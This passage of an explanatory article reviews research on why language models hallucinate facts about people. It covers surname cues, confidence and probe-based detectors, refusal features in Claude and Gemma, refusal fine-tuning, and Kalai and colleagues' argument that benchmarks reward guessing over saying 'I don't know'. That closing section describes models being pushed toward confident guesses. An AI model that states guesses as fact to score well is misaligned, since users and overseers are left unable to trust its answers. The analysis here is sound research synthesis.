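Wang and colleagues also tried refusal fine-tuning, which trains a model to answer "I don't know" to questions about people who were not in its training text. They then tested each model on 5,000 people from the training text and 5,000 others. As ρ rose, the models answered fewer questions about known people correctly and refused fewer questions about unknown people. Models with 1 billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million, but all of these models are far smaller than today's chatbots, so the result doesn't rule out an improvement in larger models.

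In a more detailed test with a medium-sized model, almost all the lost answers about known people were refusals, and hardly any were false attributes. The strong surname cue had made the model worse at distinguishing known from unknown people, so it also answered questions it should have refused. The fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the surname rule had replaced facts the models had learned.

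Surnames are therefore an unlikely explanation for errors about famous politicians. A model trained on plenty of text about Bloomberg can produce his birthplace without relying on his surname. The risk is greater for councillors and minor candidates, because a model has learned little about them and users are less likely to notice a mistake.

Models that had learned to refuse questions about some attributes of unknown people also did not start refusing questions about other attributes. If chatbots behave the same way, a developer who trains one to refuse questions about an unfamiliar candidate's birthplace may have to train it separately to refuse questions about the candidate's employer.

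Surface cues other than surnames can also interfere. In another experiment, the researchers linked the wording of a question to the attribute it asked about. One detector, based on the probability of the model's answer, was almost perfect without this link and failed badly when the link was strong. The models also refused fewer questions about unknown people. So the way a user words a question might affect whether a chatbot says it doesn't know, even if the wording doesn't change the question's meaning.

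### When a surname guess is true

In the detection tests, every answer about a new person counts as a hallucination, because no true answer exists. The detectors therefore had to identify people absent from the training text, which is not quite the same as identifying false answers. Real legislators have a birthplace even if no training document mentions it, and a guess based on a surname that predicts birthplace with 90% accuracy will usually be true.

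Such a guess is still unacceptable, because a user who asks for legislators born in a certain city wants to know where these particular people were born and cannot tell which one in ten is wrong. The experiment shows that the detectors failed to separate recalled facts from guesses, but in real use only some of those guesses would be false.

Changing only the middle name also makes the test hard, since the new person shares a first name and a surname with someone in the training text. But this overlap can't explain the main result, because the test was manageable when the surname predicted nothing and became harder only as ρ increased.

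### Confidence on real questions

Nobody can set ρ for real facts, so Wang and colleagues used co-occurrence in Wikipedia as a substitute. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B the questions in SimpleQA, a public set of short factual questions. Each model answered every question ten times, and the researchers took its most frequent answer. They then sorted the questions into five groups by the Jaccard similarity (the overlap in Wikipedia articles) between the entities in the question and those in the answer.

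For one question, a model had to name the academic society that elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. It answered "Association for Computing Machinery", but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The term "computer scientist" has a Jaccard similarity of 0.0785 with the wrong society and 0.0099 with the correct one. Her name has very low similarity with both (0.0006 and 0.0002). The model may therefore have relied on her profession, much as it might use "politician" and "New York" to produce a name.

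When similarity was higher, the models rated their confidence higher on a scale from 1 to 5, and their ten answers agreed more often. Wang and colleagues conclude that strong associations make models more confidently wrong. But they describe both results as covering the models' responses, without restricting them to false ones, and Kang and Choi's counts showed that co-occurrence also accompanies true answers.

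For example, suppose a model always reports a confidence of 5 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong. If it answers 20% of the questions in the lowest group correctly and 70% in the highest, its average confidence rises from 2.6 to 4.1, even though its confidence in false answers is 2 in both groups. To support their conclusion, Wang and colleagues would need a curve for false answers alone.

Their detection results do not have this problem, because AUROC compares false answers with true ones within each group. On GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, all the detectors did worse as similarity increased, and in the highest group most were barely better than guessing. The questions in that group may differ in other ways, such as topic, but the trend appeared in both models. The researchers used GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 through an API, so they had only the stated confidence and the agreement between answers.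 The evidence that detection fails is therefore much weaker for GPT-5 than for the two open models.

Jaccard similarity is also an imperfect substitute for ρ because it concerns particular pairs, such as Bloomberg and New York. In the synthetic data, ρ describes a rule that holds across many people with the same surname. The SimpleQA results therefore support the claim that association makes errors hard to detect, but they provide little evidence about whether models guess from surnames.

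### Why a threshold fails

Developers might try to catch guesses by having a chatbot withhold any answer below a certain confidence. Wang and colleagues prove a theorem about when this cannot work. It concerns kernel regression, a method that predicts a new case's label from labelled training cases, giving more weight to those that resemble it. The labels are +1 and −1, which could stand for "born in Russia" and "born elsewhere". Predictions further from 0 have higher confidence.

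The theorem considers a version of kernel regression that reproduces every training label exactly but still generalises well. In one part of the data, whose size depends on ρ, similar cases share a label 99% of the time, like people with a revealing surname. In the rest, each label is a coin toss, so the method can learn it only by memorising the individual case. Where 99% of the labels are +1, the average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. With enough training data, the method's confidence about a new case approaches 0.98 in the first part of the data and 0 in the second.

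A confidence threshold of 0.5 would therefore catch a guess about a new case in the coin-toss part. It would miss a guess based on the surname, because a learner that generalises from a rule is almost as confident about new cases as about those it has memorised. The researchers also consider a method that gives weight only to nearly identical cases. Its guesses would be trivial to detect, because its confidence about new cases would be close to 0, but it would not generalise at all.

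The proof covers only thresholds below 0.98. In this idealised setting, memorised cases have a confidence of exactly 1, so a threshold of 0.99 could still separate them from most new ones. This gap in confidence exists only because 1% of the labels break the rule. A language model's confidence also varies with the wording of a question, so such a narrow gap would probably be useless in practice.

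Like the synthetic tests, the theorem counts a confident answer about a new case as a failure, even though 99% of these answers would be correct. High confidence is appropriate for a rule that reliable. Confidence should be lower for a weaker rule, and at least one model has learned this. Ming, Shi and Hu (2026), in *NameBERT*, trained a small model to predict nationality from names. The name "Y. Wang" appears in their data for 14 countries, and China accounts for 56.5% of the cases. The model gave China a probability of 55.3%. A model that relies on a surname cue therefore isn't necessarily overconfident.

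How far the theorem applies to chatbots depends on how closely they resemble kernel regression. Neural networks, including transformers, behave like kernel regression if the width of their layers grows without limit, their measure of resemblance between cases stays fixed during training, and training minimises the squared error. Real language models have layers of limited width, change how they represent cases as they learn, and are trained to predict tokens, usually with a different measure of error. The theorem shows that the problem can arise in a simple learner with no defect in its training method, but the evidence that it arises in language models comes from the experiments.

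### Names of real politicians

None of these experiments tested lists of politicians. The closest measurements are in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026). Dasanaike instructed models to classify people, including some officeholders, by race, caste or religious sect.

| Officeholders and categories | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 | GLM-4.7 |
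|---|---|---|---|
| US local officials: race | 90.4% | 82.6% | 82.8% |
| Indian members of parliament: Scheduled Caste or Scheduled Tribe | 99.2% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Village council heads in Rajasthan: four caste categories | 57.0% | 50.0% | 45.3% |

The models also received each US official's city. Without it, Gemini's accuracy fell to 81.4%. Always answering "white" would have been correct for about 65% of the officials.

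The Indian members of parliament held seats that the law reserves for Scheduled Castes (historically disadvantaged Dalit communities) or Scheduled Tribes (Indigenous communities), so their group is certain. Gemini misclassified only one of 130, but it had just two options. It may also have recalled some members instead of inferring their group from their names, because members of a national parliament appear in many texts. Gemini was wrong about more than 40% of village heads in Rajasthan, who are much more obscure and whose names often lack caste markers.

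Models are less likely to be relying on recall when they classify ordinary American voters. Dasanaike's later *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that accuracy held up for voters who registered after the models' training data ended and for artificially generated names. The models must therefore have used patterns shared across names.

Where naming patterns overlap, the models tended to choose the largest group too often. In an extreme case, GPT-5.4 mini labelled 91% of voters as white when set to reason at length, although the sample had equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. Only 33% of its answers were correct, compared with 73% when reasoning was switched off. If a chatbot relied on names in this way, it would tend to leave people out of lists of minority politicians and add wrong names to lists of majority politicians.

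Names also identify a region more reliably than a country. When Ming and colleagues asked GPT-5 for a nationality on the basis of a name alone, it chose the right one of 99 countries 58.6% of the time. When they merged the countries into 12 broad groups, its accuracy rose to 79.1%. They mention "Andrey Ivanov", a name found in both Russia and Ukraine. A list of politicians from either country could therefore attract wrong names from the other. (The true labels in this test came from the countries where researchers worked, so some of GPT-5's supposed errors may have been correct.)

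A model may also link a name to a group through famous people who share it. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) proposes using such links to predict nationality, by having a language model recall well-known people with the same name and then vote on the nationality. For "Tanaka", the model might recall Kakuei Tanaka, a former prime minister of Japan. It is unclear whether models do this without being instructed to.

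Dasanaike tested whether models can infer religion from names, using Lebanese voters, whose sect appears in the electoral register. In the later study, Gemini identified the right sect out of seven for 66.5% of voters. It was right for 97.2% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 34.2% of Greek Catholics. No study cited here measures how often models assign a religion or a party to real politicians from their names.

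Even for race and caste, the measurements show only that models can use names when told to classify people, not how often a chatbot does so when a user asks for a list. To find out, a researcher could choose little-known legislators whose surnames are typical of a group they don't belong to, and check whether they appear on the chatbot's lists of that group more often than colleagues whose surnames don't suggest membership.

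## Why does the model give no sign that a name is wrong?

ChatGPT's list of politicians born in New York presented Bloomberg in the same way as Trump, so a reader could not tell which of them was born elsewhere. The chatbot could express doubt or decline to answer, or its developer could measure the model's internal activity and hold back names that look unreliable. Both approaches require that activity to differ between true and false answers.

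In the experiment with invented people, detectors that looked for such differences failed once surnames predicted the answers. But the training text contained nothing about the people the models were guessing about, whereas there is plenty of text about Bloomberg, so errors about him need to be tested separately.

### Correct answers that a model fails to give

Some research suggests that models contain usable information about which facts they have learned. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict whether it had learned a given fact. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) cites two later studies, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad and colleagues) and *Inside-Out* (Gekhman and colleagues), as evidence that probes can find correct knowledge in a model even while it gives a wrong answer.

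*HACK* adds a test of this idea. The researchers put trivia questions to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and counted an answer as known if the model got it right in six out of six attempts. They then asked the known questions again after various introductions, some of which resembled ordinary requests for help and some of which told the model to be accurate. The models now got between about 4% and 14% of these questions wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had correctly given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate it answered "Arctic fox". (The new prompts also contained one worked example instead of three, which may explain some of the changes.)

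To check that the knowledge was still available, the researchers altered the models' internal activity during the answer. They averaged the activity for correct answers and for wrong ones, and added a multiple of the difference to 48 attention heads:

adjusted activity = original activity + α × (average for correct answers − average for wrong answers)

The constant α sets the strength of the adjustment. The adjustment is the same for every question and contains no facts about Greenland, so it should help only if the model already has the right answer. In one of the two question sets, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of those on questions the models had never answered correctly. This difference supports the view that the models had the right answers to the known questions. But 79% to 87% of the errors on known questions remained, so a developer cannot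 rely on this method to produce the right answer.

The Bloomberg example looks like an error of this kind, since the direct question about his birthplace got the right answer.

### Features that respond to familiar names

A model might also give a warning if it detected whether a name had appeared in its training text. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal activity into features similar to those traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

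They first asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. If a model got at least two attributes of an entity right, they labelled the entity as known, and if it got all of them wrong, as unknown. They dropped the cases in between. Then they gave every feature a score:

separation score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

Some features in the middle layers had high scores for all four types of entity. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on "Turquoise Submarine", which is not a Beatles song.

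The researchers then tested whether these features affect refusals in the chatbot version of Gemma 2 2B. When they strengthened the feature for unknown names, the model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they removed this feature's direction from the model's weights, it refused much less often. Strengthening the feature for known names reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent details about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

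These features also affect recall. In the last of its three steps, attention heads extract an attribute from the subject's name. The feature for unknown names reduced these heads' attention to the name, and the feature for known names increased it. A model that treats a name as familiar is therefore less likely to refuse and more likely to use what it has learned about that person.

Such features could provide a useful warning about an obscure councillor, but probably not about Bloomberg. His name is familiar whether the question is about his office or his birthplace, and a model can answer one correctly and the other incorrectly.

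Ferrando and colleagues also searched for features that distinguish right answers from wrong ones before the model begins its answer. The best one they found in an earlier small Gemma chatbot was active on text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. It detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, which is clearly better than guessing. But the researchers did not sort the errors by how much the model had learned about the subject, so much of that score may come from errors about obscure names.

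### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in which they traced the path from Dallas to Austin. They asked which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name the model had no information about, and it produced an apology and a statement that it could find no record of him. They traced the apology to a group of features they labelled "can't answer". Features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the chatbot help activate this group, so refusal appears to be the default.

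When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". To test this explanation, the researchers activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin. The model then named a sport apparently at random, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, some answers began with words such as "Hypothetical".

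This mechanism can fail without any interference. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and a co-author of the study, it said it could not confidently name one. The features for known entities were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude refused to answer about Karpathy too.

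Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, explains such errors as cases in which Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. That description is too narrow for the Karpathy example. Although the model lacked the particular fact in the question, it linked him to deep learning and named a famous paper from that field, much as ChatGPT linked Bloomberg to New York. A familiar name can therefore remove the refusal even if the model has learned plenty about the person but not the fact the user wants.

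The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to produce these effects, and activating the features for unknown names did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. The model they studied is from 2024, and a newer Claude may handle unfamiliar questions differently.

If the mechanism extends to lists, it may work even less well there. A request for politicians born in New York includes the name of a city that appears often in every chatbot's training text. Features for known entities could respond to "New York" and suppress the refusal before the model has produced any politician's name. Lindsey and colleagues did not test such requests, so this is conjecture.

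### Sorting errors by how much they depend on the subject

If familiarity decides whether a model answers, its internal states should be much the same when it gives false answers about familiar people as when it gives true ones. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tests this prediction. The terms "associated hallucination" and "unassociated hallucination" come from that paper.

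Cheang and colleagues took 12,293 facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into unfinished sentences such as "The name of the father of [person] is". Each fact gave a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They left out kinds of facts that sources can give at different levels of detail, such as a location that one source gives as a city and another as a country. Two open models completed the sentences, LLaMA-3-8B with about 8 billion parameters and Mistral-7B-v0.3 with about 7 billion.

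The researchers ran each sentence a second time while blocking attention from the subject's tokens, and measured how far the probabilities of the next token moved, using the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. If P(t) is the probability of token t in the normal run and Q(t) its probability in the blocked run, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(t) log₂ [P(t) / M(t)] + ½ Σ Q(t) log₂ [Q(t) / M(t)]

where M(t) is the average of P(t) and Q(t), and each sum covers all tokens. With these base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if the two runs have no possible token in common.

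In an invented example with two possible tokens, the normal probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If blocking the name changes them to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 0.28. If it changes them to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence is 0.01, because the model would have given nearly the same answer for anyone.

Cheang and colleagues classified a false answer as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

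| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

By this standard, 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's were associated. These shares depend heavily on the chosen threshold, which is the average for correct answers. Many correct answers must fall below that average, so an error can depend on the subject as much as they do and still count as unassociated. With a lower threshold, more errors would count as associated.

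The test also counts a guess based on a surname as associated if the surname changes the answer enough. Such guesses probably explain few of these cases, because obscure people have surnames too, yet only 1% of the answers about the least popular subjects were associated hallucinations.

Measurements inside LLaMA supported the prediction. The subject's vector was about as large for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, but up to 5% smaller for unassociated ones. At the last position of the sentence, the vectors for different people started with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated hallucinations, which suggests that each vector had taken on information about its own subject. Among unassociated hallucinations, it was still about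 0.5.

### Detectors that miss associated hallucinations

Cheang and colleagues then tested whether common detection methods could distinguish false answers from correct ones. They trained probes on 1,000 correct and 1,000 false answers and tested them on 200 of each. They did this twice, once with only associated hallucinations as the false answers and once with only unassociated ones. They also tried signals that need no access to the model's internal activity. The table gives the AUROC values for LLaMA-3-8B.

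| Signal | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the subject's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last position to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Vector at the last position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

The results for Mistral followed the same pattern. The probability of the answer was no better than chance at detecting associated hallucinations, so showing it beside each name in a chatbot would not help users spot them.

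The row for page views shows that a person's popularity separates unassociated hallucinations from correct answers almost as well as the probes do, even though popularity does not depend on the model's answer. Much of what the probes pick up may be the person's obscurity, which would help explain why these errors are so easy to detect.

The gap between the columns partly reflects how the researchers sorted the errors. They defined associated hallucinations by a strong flow of information from the subject, so a detector that measures this flow was bound to detect them poorly. The probability of the answer may be a poor detector for a similar reason, since a strong influence from the subject tends to concentrate the probability on a few tokens. The best evidence therefore comes from the probe on the vector at the last position. It could use any pattern in that vector, including a direct sign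 of truth if one existed, but it reached only 0.69.

A score of 0.69 means that some signal exists, but it would be hard to use. At a middle setting, this probe caught 60% of the associated hallucinations and wrongly flagged 32% of the correct answers. For unassociated hallucinations, it caught 87% and wrongly flagged 7.5% of the correct answers. A stricter setting reduced the false alarms for associated hallucinations to 23%, but the probe then caught only 43% of those hallucinations.

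None of these tests covers the confidence a model expresses in words, which is what users see most often. Cheang and colleagues did not ask the models to state how sure they were, and did not study models that reason before answering. A chatbot that first writes out information about a person may detect a contradiction that would not come up if it only completed a single sentence.

### Training a model to refuse

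Developers can also use refusal fine-tuning, though their scoring rules may encourage the chatbot to guess. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 correct answers, left unchanged, and 1,000 false answers, replaced with refusals. The false answers were unassociated hallucinations for one version and associated hallucinations for the other. The researchers then tested whether the refusals of both versions carried over to new questions.

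The LLaMA version that learned from unassociated hallucinations refused 82% of new questions that had led to such hallucinations. But it refused only 28% of the questions that had led to associated hallucinations, close to the 29.5% it refused of those the original model had answered correctly. This suggests that it had learned to refuse questions about unfamiliar people rather than questions it would answer falsely.

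The version trained on associated hallucinations did little better on new questions that lead to them, refusing 33%. It refused 23.5% of the questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the variety among associated hallucinations. Each vector carries information about its own subject, so 1,000 examples may share no pattern the model can learn. More examples or a larger model might help, but the experiment did not test either.

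### Errors about popular people

The researchers also divided the subjects into three groups by their monthly Wikipedia page views, as a rough measure of how often training text mentions them. For LLaMA-3-8B, the lowest and highest groups looked like this:

| Subjects | Correct | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most popular | 52% | 14% | 34% |

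About 29% of the errors about the most popular people were associated, compared with about 1% for the least popular. Users probably ask more often about well-known politicians than obscure ones, so detectors will miss a larger share of the errors they see than the overall figure of 16% suggests. Even for popular people, more than two thirds of the errors were unassociated and should be easier to detect.

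These figures also show how little a detector might help in practice. If the probe works as well on answers about popular people as it did in the general test, then in 100 such answers the middle setting would catch about 8 of the 14 associated hallucinations and also flag about 17 of the 52 correct answers. A developer who withheld every flagged answer would therefore remove about two correct answers for each associated hallucination.

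Bloomberg's place on the New York list resembles an associated hallucination, but applying this study to lists is an inference, because every test sentence began with a person and ended with a fact about them. The equivalent test for lists would block attention from "New York" and measure how much this lowers the probability that the model names Bloomberg. Cheang and colleagues give Chicago as Obama's birthplace as an example of a false answer that comes from association, but they did not test birthplaces.

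### Errors that a model makes with high certainty

An error can also be hard to catch when the model could have given the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured how certain a model is when it makes such an error. As in *HACK*, they chose trivia questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then tried to provoke errors with a new introduction. One introduction was a child's request for help with a school project, and another was a story, with deliberate spelling mistakes, about two students preparing for a test.

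They measured certainty in three ways:

- the probability of the first token of the answer,
- the gap between the two most probable first tokens,
- semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread.

The threshold for each measure was the one that best separated wrong answers from right ones, meaning that it minimised the number of certain errors plus the number of uncertain correct answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still counted as certain. In *HACK*, where all the introductions in this test resembled normal requests, the range was 9% to 43%.

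These percentages cover only errors on questions the model can answer, and such errors were uncommon. Even if the highest rates from *HACK* applied together (14% errors, 43% of them certain), only about 6% of those questions would lead to a confident error. The figures also do not show how often ordinary users meet such errors, because the researchers chose introductions to provoke them.

However, a model that made a confident error after one introduction was much more likely than chance to make one on the same question after the other. For Llama on one question set, the two groups of confident errors had a Jaccard similarity of 27%, compared with 4% for randomly chosen groups of errors of the same size.

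Training a model as a chatbot made its certainty less informative. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the chatbot version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Certainty in errors was at least as high in the Gemma model with 27 billion parameters as in the version with 9 billion.

In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues compared methods for catching these confident errors. Prompting the model to reflect on its answer worked worst, and measures of certainty worked better. Probes on the model's internal activity worked best, catching confident errors almost as well as errors in general. Training a probe on a larger share of confident errors improved its results by 1 to 5 percentage points.

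This seems to conflict with the weak probe results in Cheang and colleagues' study, possibly because the two studies selected their errors differently. In *HACK*, the model could give the correct answer to every question, so a probe may have detected a mismatch between the answer the model gave and the one it had learned. An associated hallucination doesn't have to involve that mismatch, because the model may never have learned who the person's father was.

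Probes may therefore work better than an AUROC of 0.69 suggests for politicians whose birthplace the model can give correctly. This would mainly help developers, because a probe needs access to the model's internal activity, which users of commercial chatbots do not have. Probes would also need testing on lists, which neither study included.

### Why asking again may not expose the error

Users can at least repeat a question and compare the answers. This works well when the model has no strong candidate. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer with probability p each time. The chance that k separate answers all agree on it is

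pᵏ

If p is 0.3, five answers agree only about 0.2% of the time, and the disagreement warns the user. If p is 0.95, they agree 77% of the time. The formula makes no reference to truth, so a false answer with a probability of 0.95 looks exactly as stable as a true one. (These probabilities are invented.)

Semantic entropy has the same weakness, although it recognises that "New York" and "New York City" mean the same. Simhi and colleagues calculate it approximately as

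SE ≈ −(1/C) × Σ log p(cᵢ | x)

where x is the prompt, C is the number of different meanings among the answers and p(cᵢ | x) is the probability of the i-th meaning. If all the answers mean the same, C is 1, the probability is 1 and the entropy is 0. With five answers of five different meanings, each with a probability of 0.2, the entropy is about 1.6, using natural logarithms. A model that always gives New York as Bloomberg's birthplace would score 0, the value for complete certainty.

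Both research groups found this weakness in practice. In Cheang and colleagues' test, agreement among five answers was much worse at detecting associated hallucinations than unassociated ones. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues compared three methods of withholding uncertain answers, and the one based on how much sampled answers varied let the most errors through.

Asking for the same list repeatedly can even favour the wrong names. In an invented example, a user asks ten times for politicians born in New York. Bloomberg appears in nine of the lists, and a little-known legislator who was born there appears in one. If the user keeps only the names that appear in at least half of the lists, the legislator is dropped and Bloomberg is kept. The count measures how strongly the model associates each name with the request, and the same association produces Bloomberg's name each time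 he appears.

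## Does training reward a guess over an admission of ignorance?

A chatbot that can't detect its own false answers could at least decline to answer more often. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Their explanation has two parts. Pretraining makes some false statements statistically unavoidable, even if every training document is true. Developers then use tests to help choose between models, and on those tests a guess may earn a point but "I don't know" never does. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

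### Judging a statement and generating one

Kalai and colleagues link hallucination to the easier task of judging whether a given text is valid. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones, which includes admissions of ignorance, and a set E of errors. A language model assigns each text a probability, so they use it for the easier task too, classifying a text as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as an error otherwise.

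The test for this judge is a mixture. Half of it consists of valid texts, as often as they occur in the kind of text the model learns from, and the other half of errors picked at random. The theorem is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the mixture that the judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| / |E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong.
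- δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and the share of real text they make up.

In an invented example, the texts state the birthdays of 100 legislators, each equally often. The model has learned 80 of the birthdays and spreads its remaining probability evenly over all 365 dates for the other 20 people. As a judge, it accepts the 80 true statements it has learned and rejects every statement about the other 20 people, including the 20 true ones. True statements make up half of the mixture, so it misjudges 10% of the whole. |V| / |E| is 100 / 36,400, or about 0.3%, and δ is 0. The theorem therefore guarantees an error rate of at least 19.7%, and the actual rate is 19.9%.

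A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because it puts all its probability on a phrase that is rare in real text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if the accepted texts had too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities by the same factor would improve the model's predictions. Later training can undo this, so Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise answers "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

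### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them one by one. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove a bound that uses the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2 / |E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. They summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. This leaves out the corrections. With a million examples and a δ of 0, the guaranteed rate is only about 8%, and it takes 100 million examples to bring it to 18%.

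The argument goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If a fifth of the facts in a sample appear only once, about a fifth of the facts that come up next will be new. The model cannot know these new facts, though it may have memorised the ones it saw once. In practice, researchers have to estimate such quantities indirectly, as *Innovation* (2026) points out about an earlier version of this theory.

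This explains errors about an obscure councillor whose birthplace appears in one local newspaper or none, but not errors about Bloomberg, whose birthplace appears in many biographies. When every fact appears repeatedly, the singleton rate is zero, so the bound implies no minimum error rate.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues discuss a similar gap in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the Nature version of their paper. References to books and articles usually appear in several places, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models often invent them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the models represent such facts poorly.

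### A distinction the model cannot represent

A weak model can get even a common fact wrong. Kalai and colleagues write opt for the smallest share of the mixture that any judge based on a given type of model could get wrong. For questions with C possible answers, exactly one of them right,

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

The paper's example is the trigram model, an older model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model gives each ending the same probability after either prompt. Here C is 2 and opt is 1/2, so the model is wrong at least half the time, however much text it has learned from.

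A chatbot that ignored the relation in a question would have the same problem with Bloomberg. Suppose a user names Bloomberg and a legislator born in New York, then asks which of them was born in the city and which was its mayor. If the chatbot treats "born" and "mayor" alike, it will be wrong half the time on average. Training on more biographies of Bloomberg wouldn't help. This argument therefore fits the case of a wrong officeholder better than the argument about rare facts does.

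The fit is still loose, because today's models can represent the distinction. Popovič and Färber's probes could usually identify the relation inside a model, and a chatbot may give Boston when asked directly. Kalai and colleagues also mention models that could represent a distinction but have learned it badly, and opt sets no minimum error rate for those models.

The bound also becomes very weak for list questions. If the model can name any of 1,000 politicians, the formula guarantees only that the error rate is at least 0.1%, although a model that ignored the relation would be wrong at least half the time. The errors in the mixture are picked at random, so Bloomberg is one of 999 wrong names and accepting him hardly affects opt. The theory is compatible with associated hallucinations, but it doesn't predict how common they are or which names they involve.

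### What a guess is worth

Developers usually train a pretrained model further, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue in a preprint that common tests work against this. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade each answer as right or wrong, with no credit for declining to answer. Some tests, such as HalluLens from 2025, are designed to measure hallucination, but the researchers cite a report that such tests "have struggled to gain traction".

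With one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, and "I don't know" earns 0. Any guess with a chance of being right is better than abstaining. If a wrong answer costs L points, an answer that is right with probability p earns on average

p − L × (1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as does the version in Nature.)

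Applied to a list, this scores each name separately. The confidences in this example are invented.

| Confidence in the name | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Without a penalty for wrong names, the model scores best by including the doubtful name, which has a 20% chance of being right, and every other name that could be right. This adds to the pressure to fill a list. With a penalty of 3 points, including the doubtful name lowers the score by 2.2 points on average, so the model should leave it out.

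The result changes if the grader marks the list as a whole. Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains even one falsehood. If each of ten names independently has a 90% chance of being right, the list has only a 35% chance of being entirely correct. With a penalty of 3 for an error, a model should withhold the whole list, even though nine of the ten names are correct on average. Scoring each name separately makes more sense for lists.

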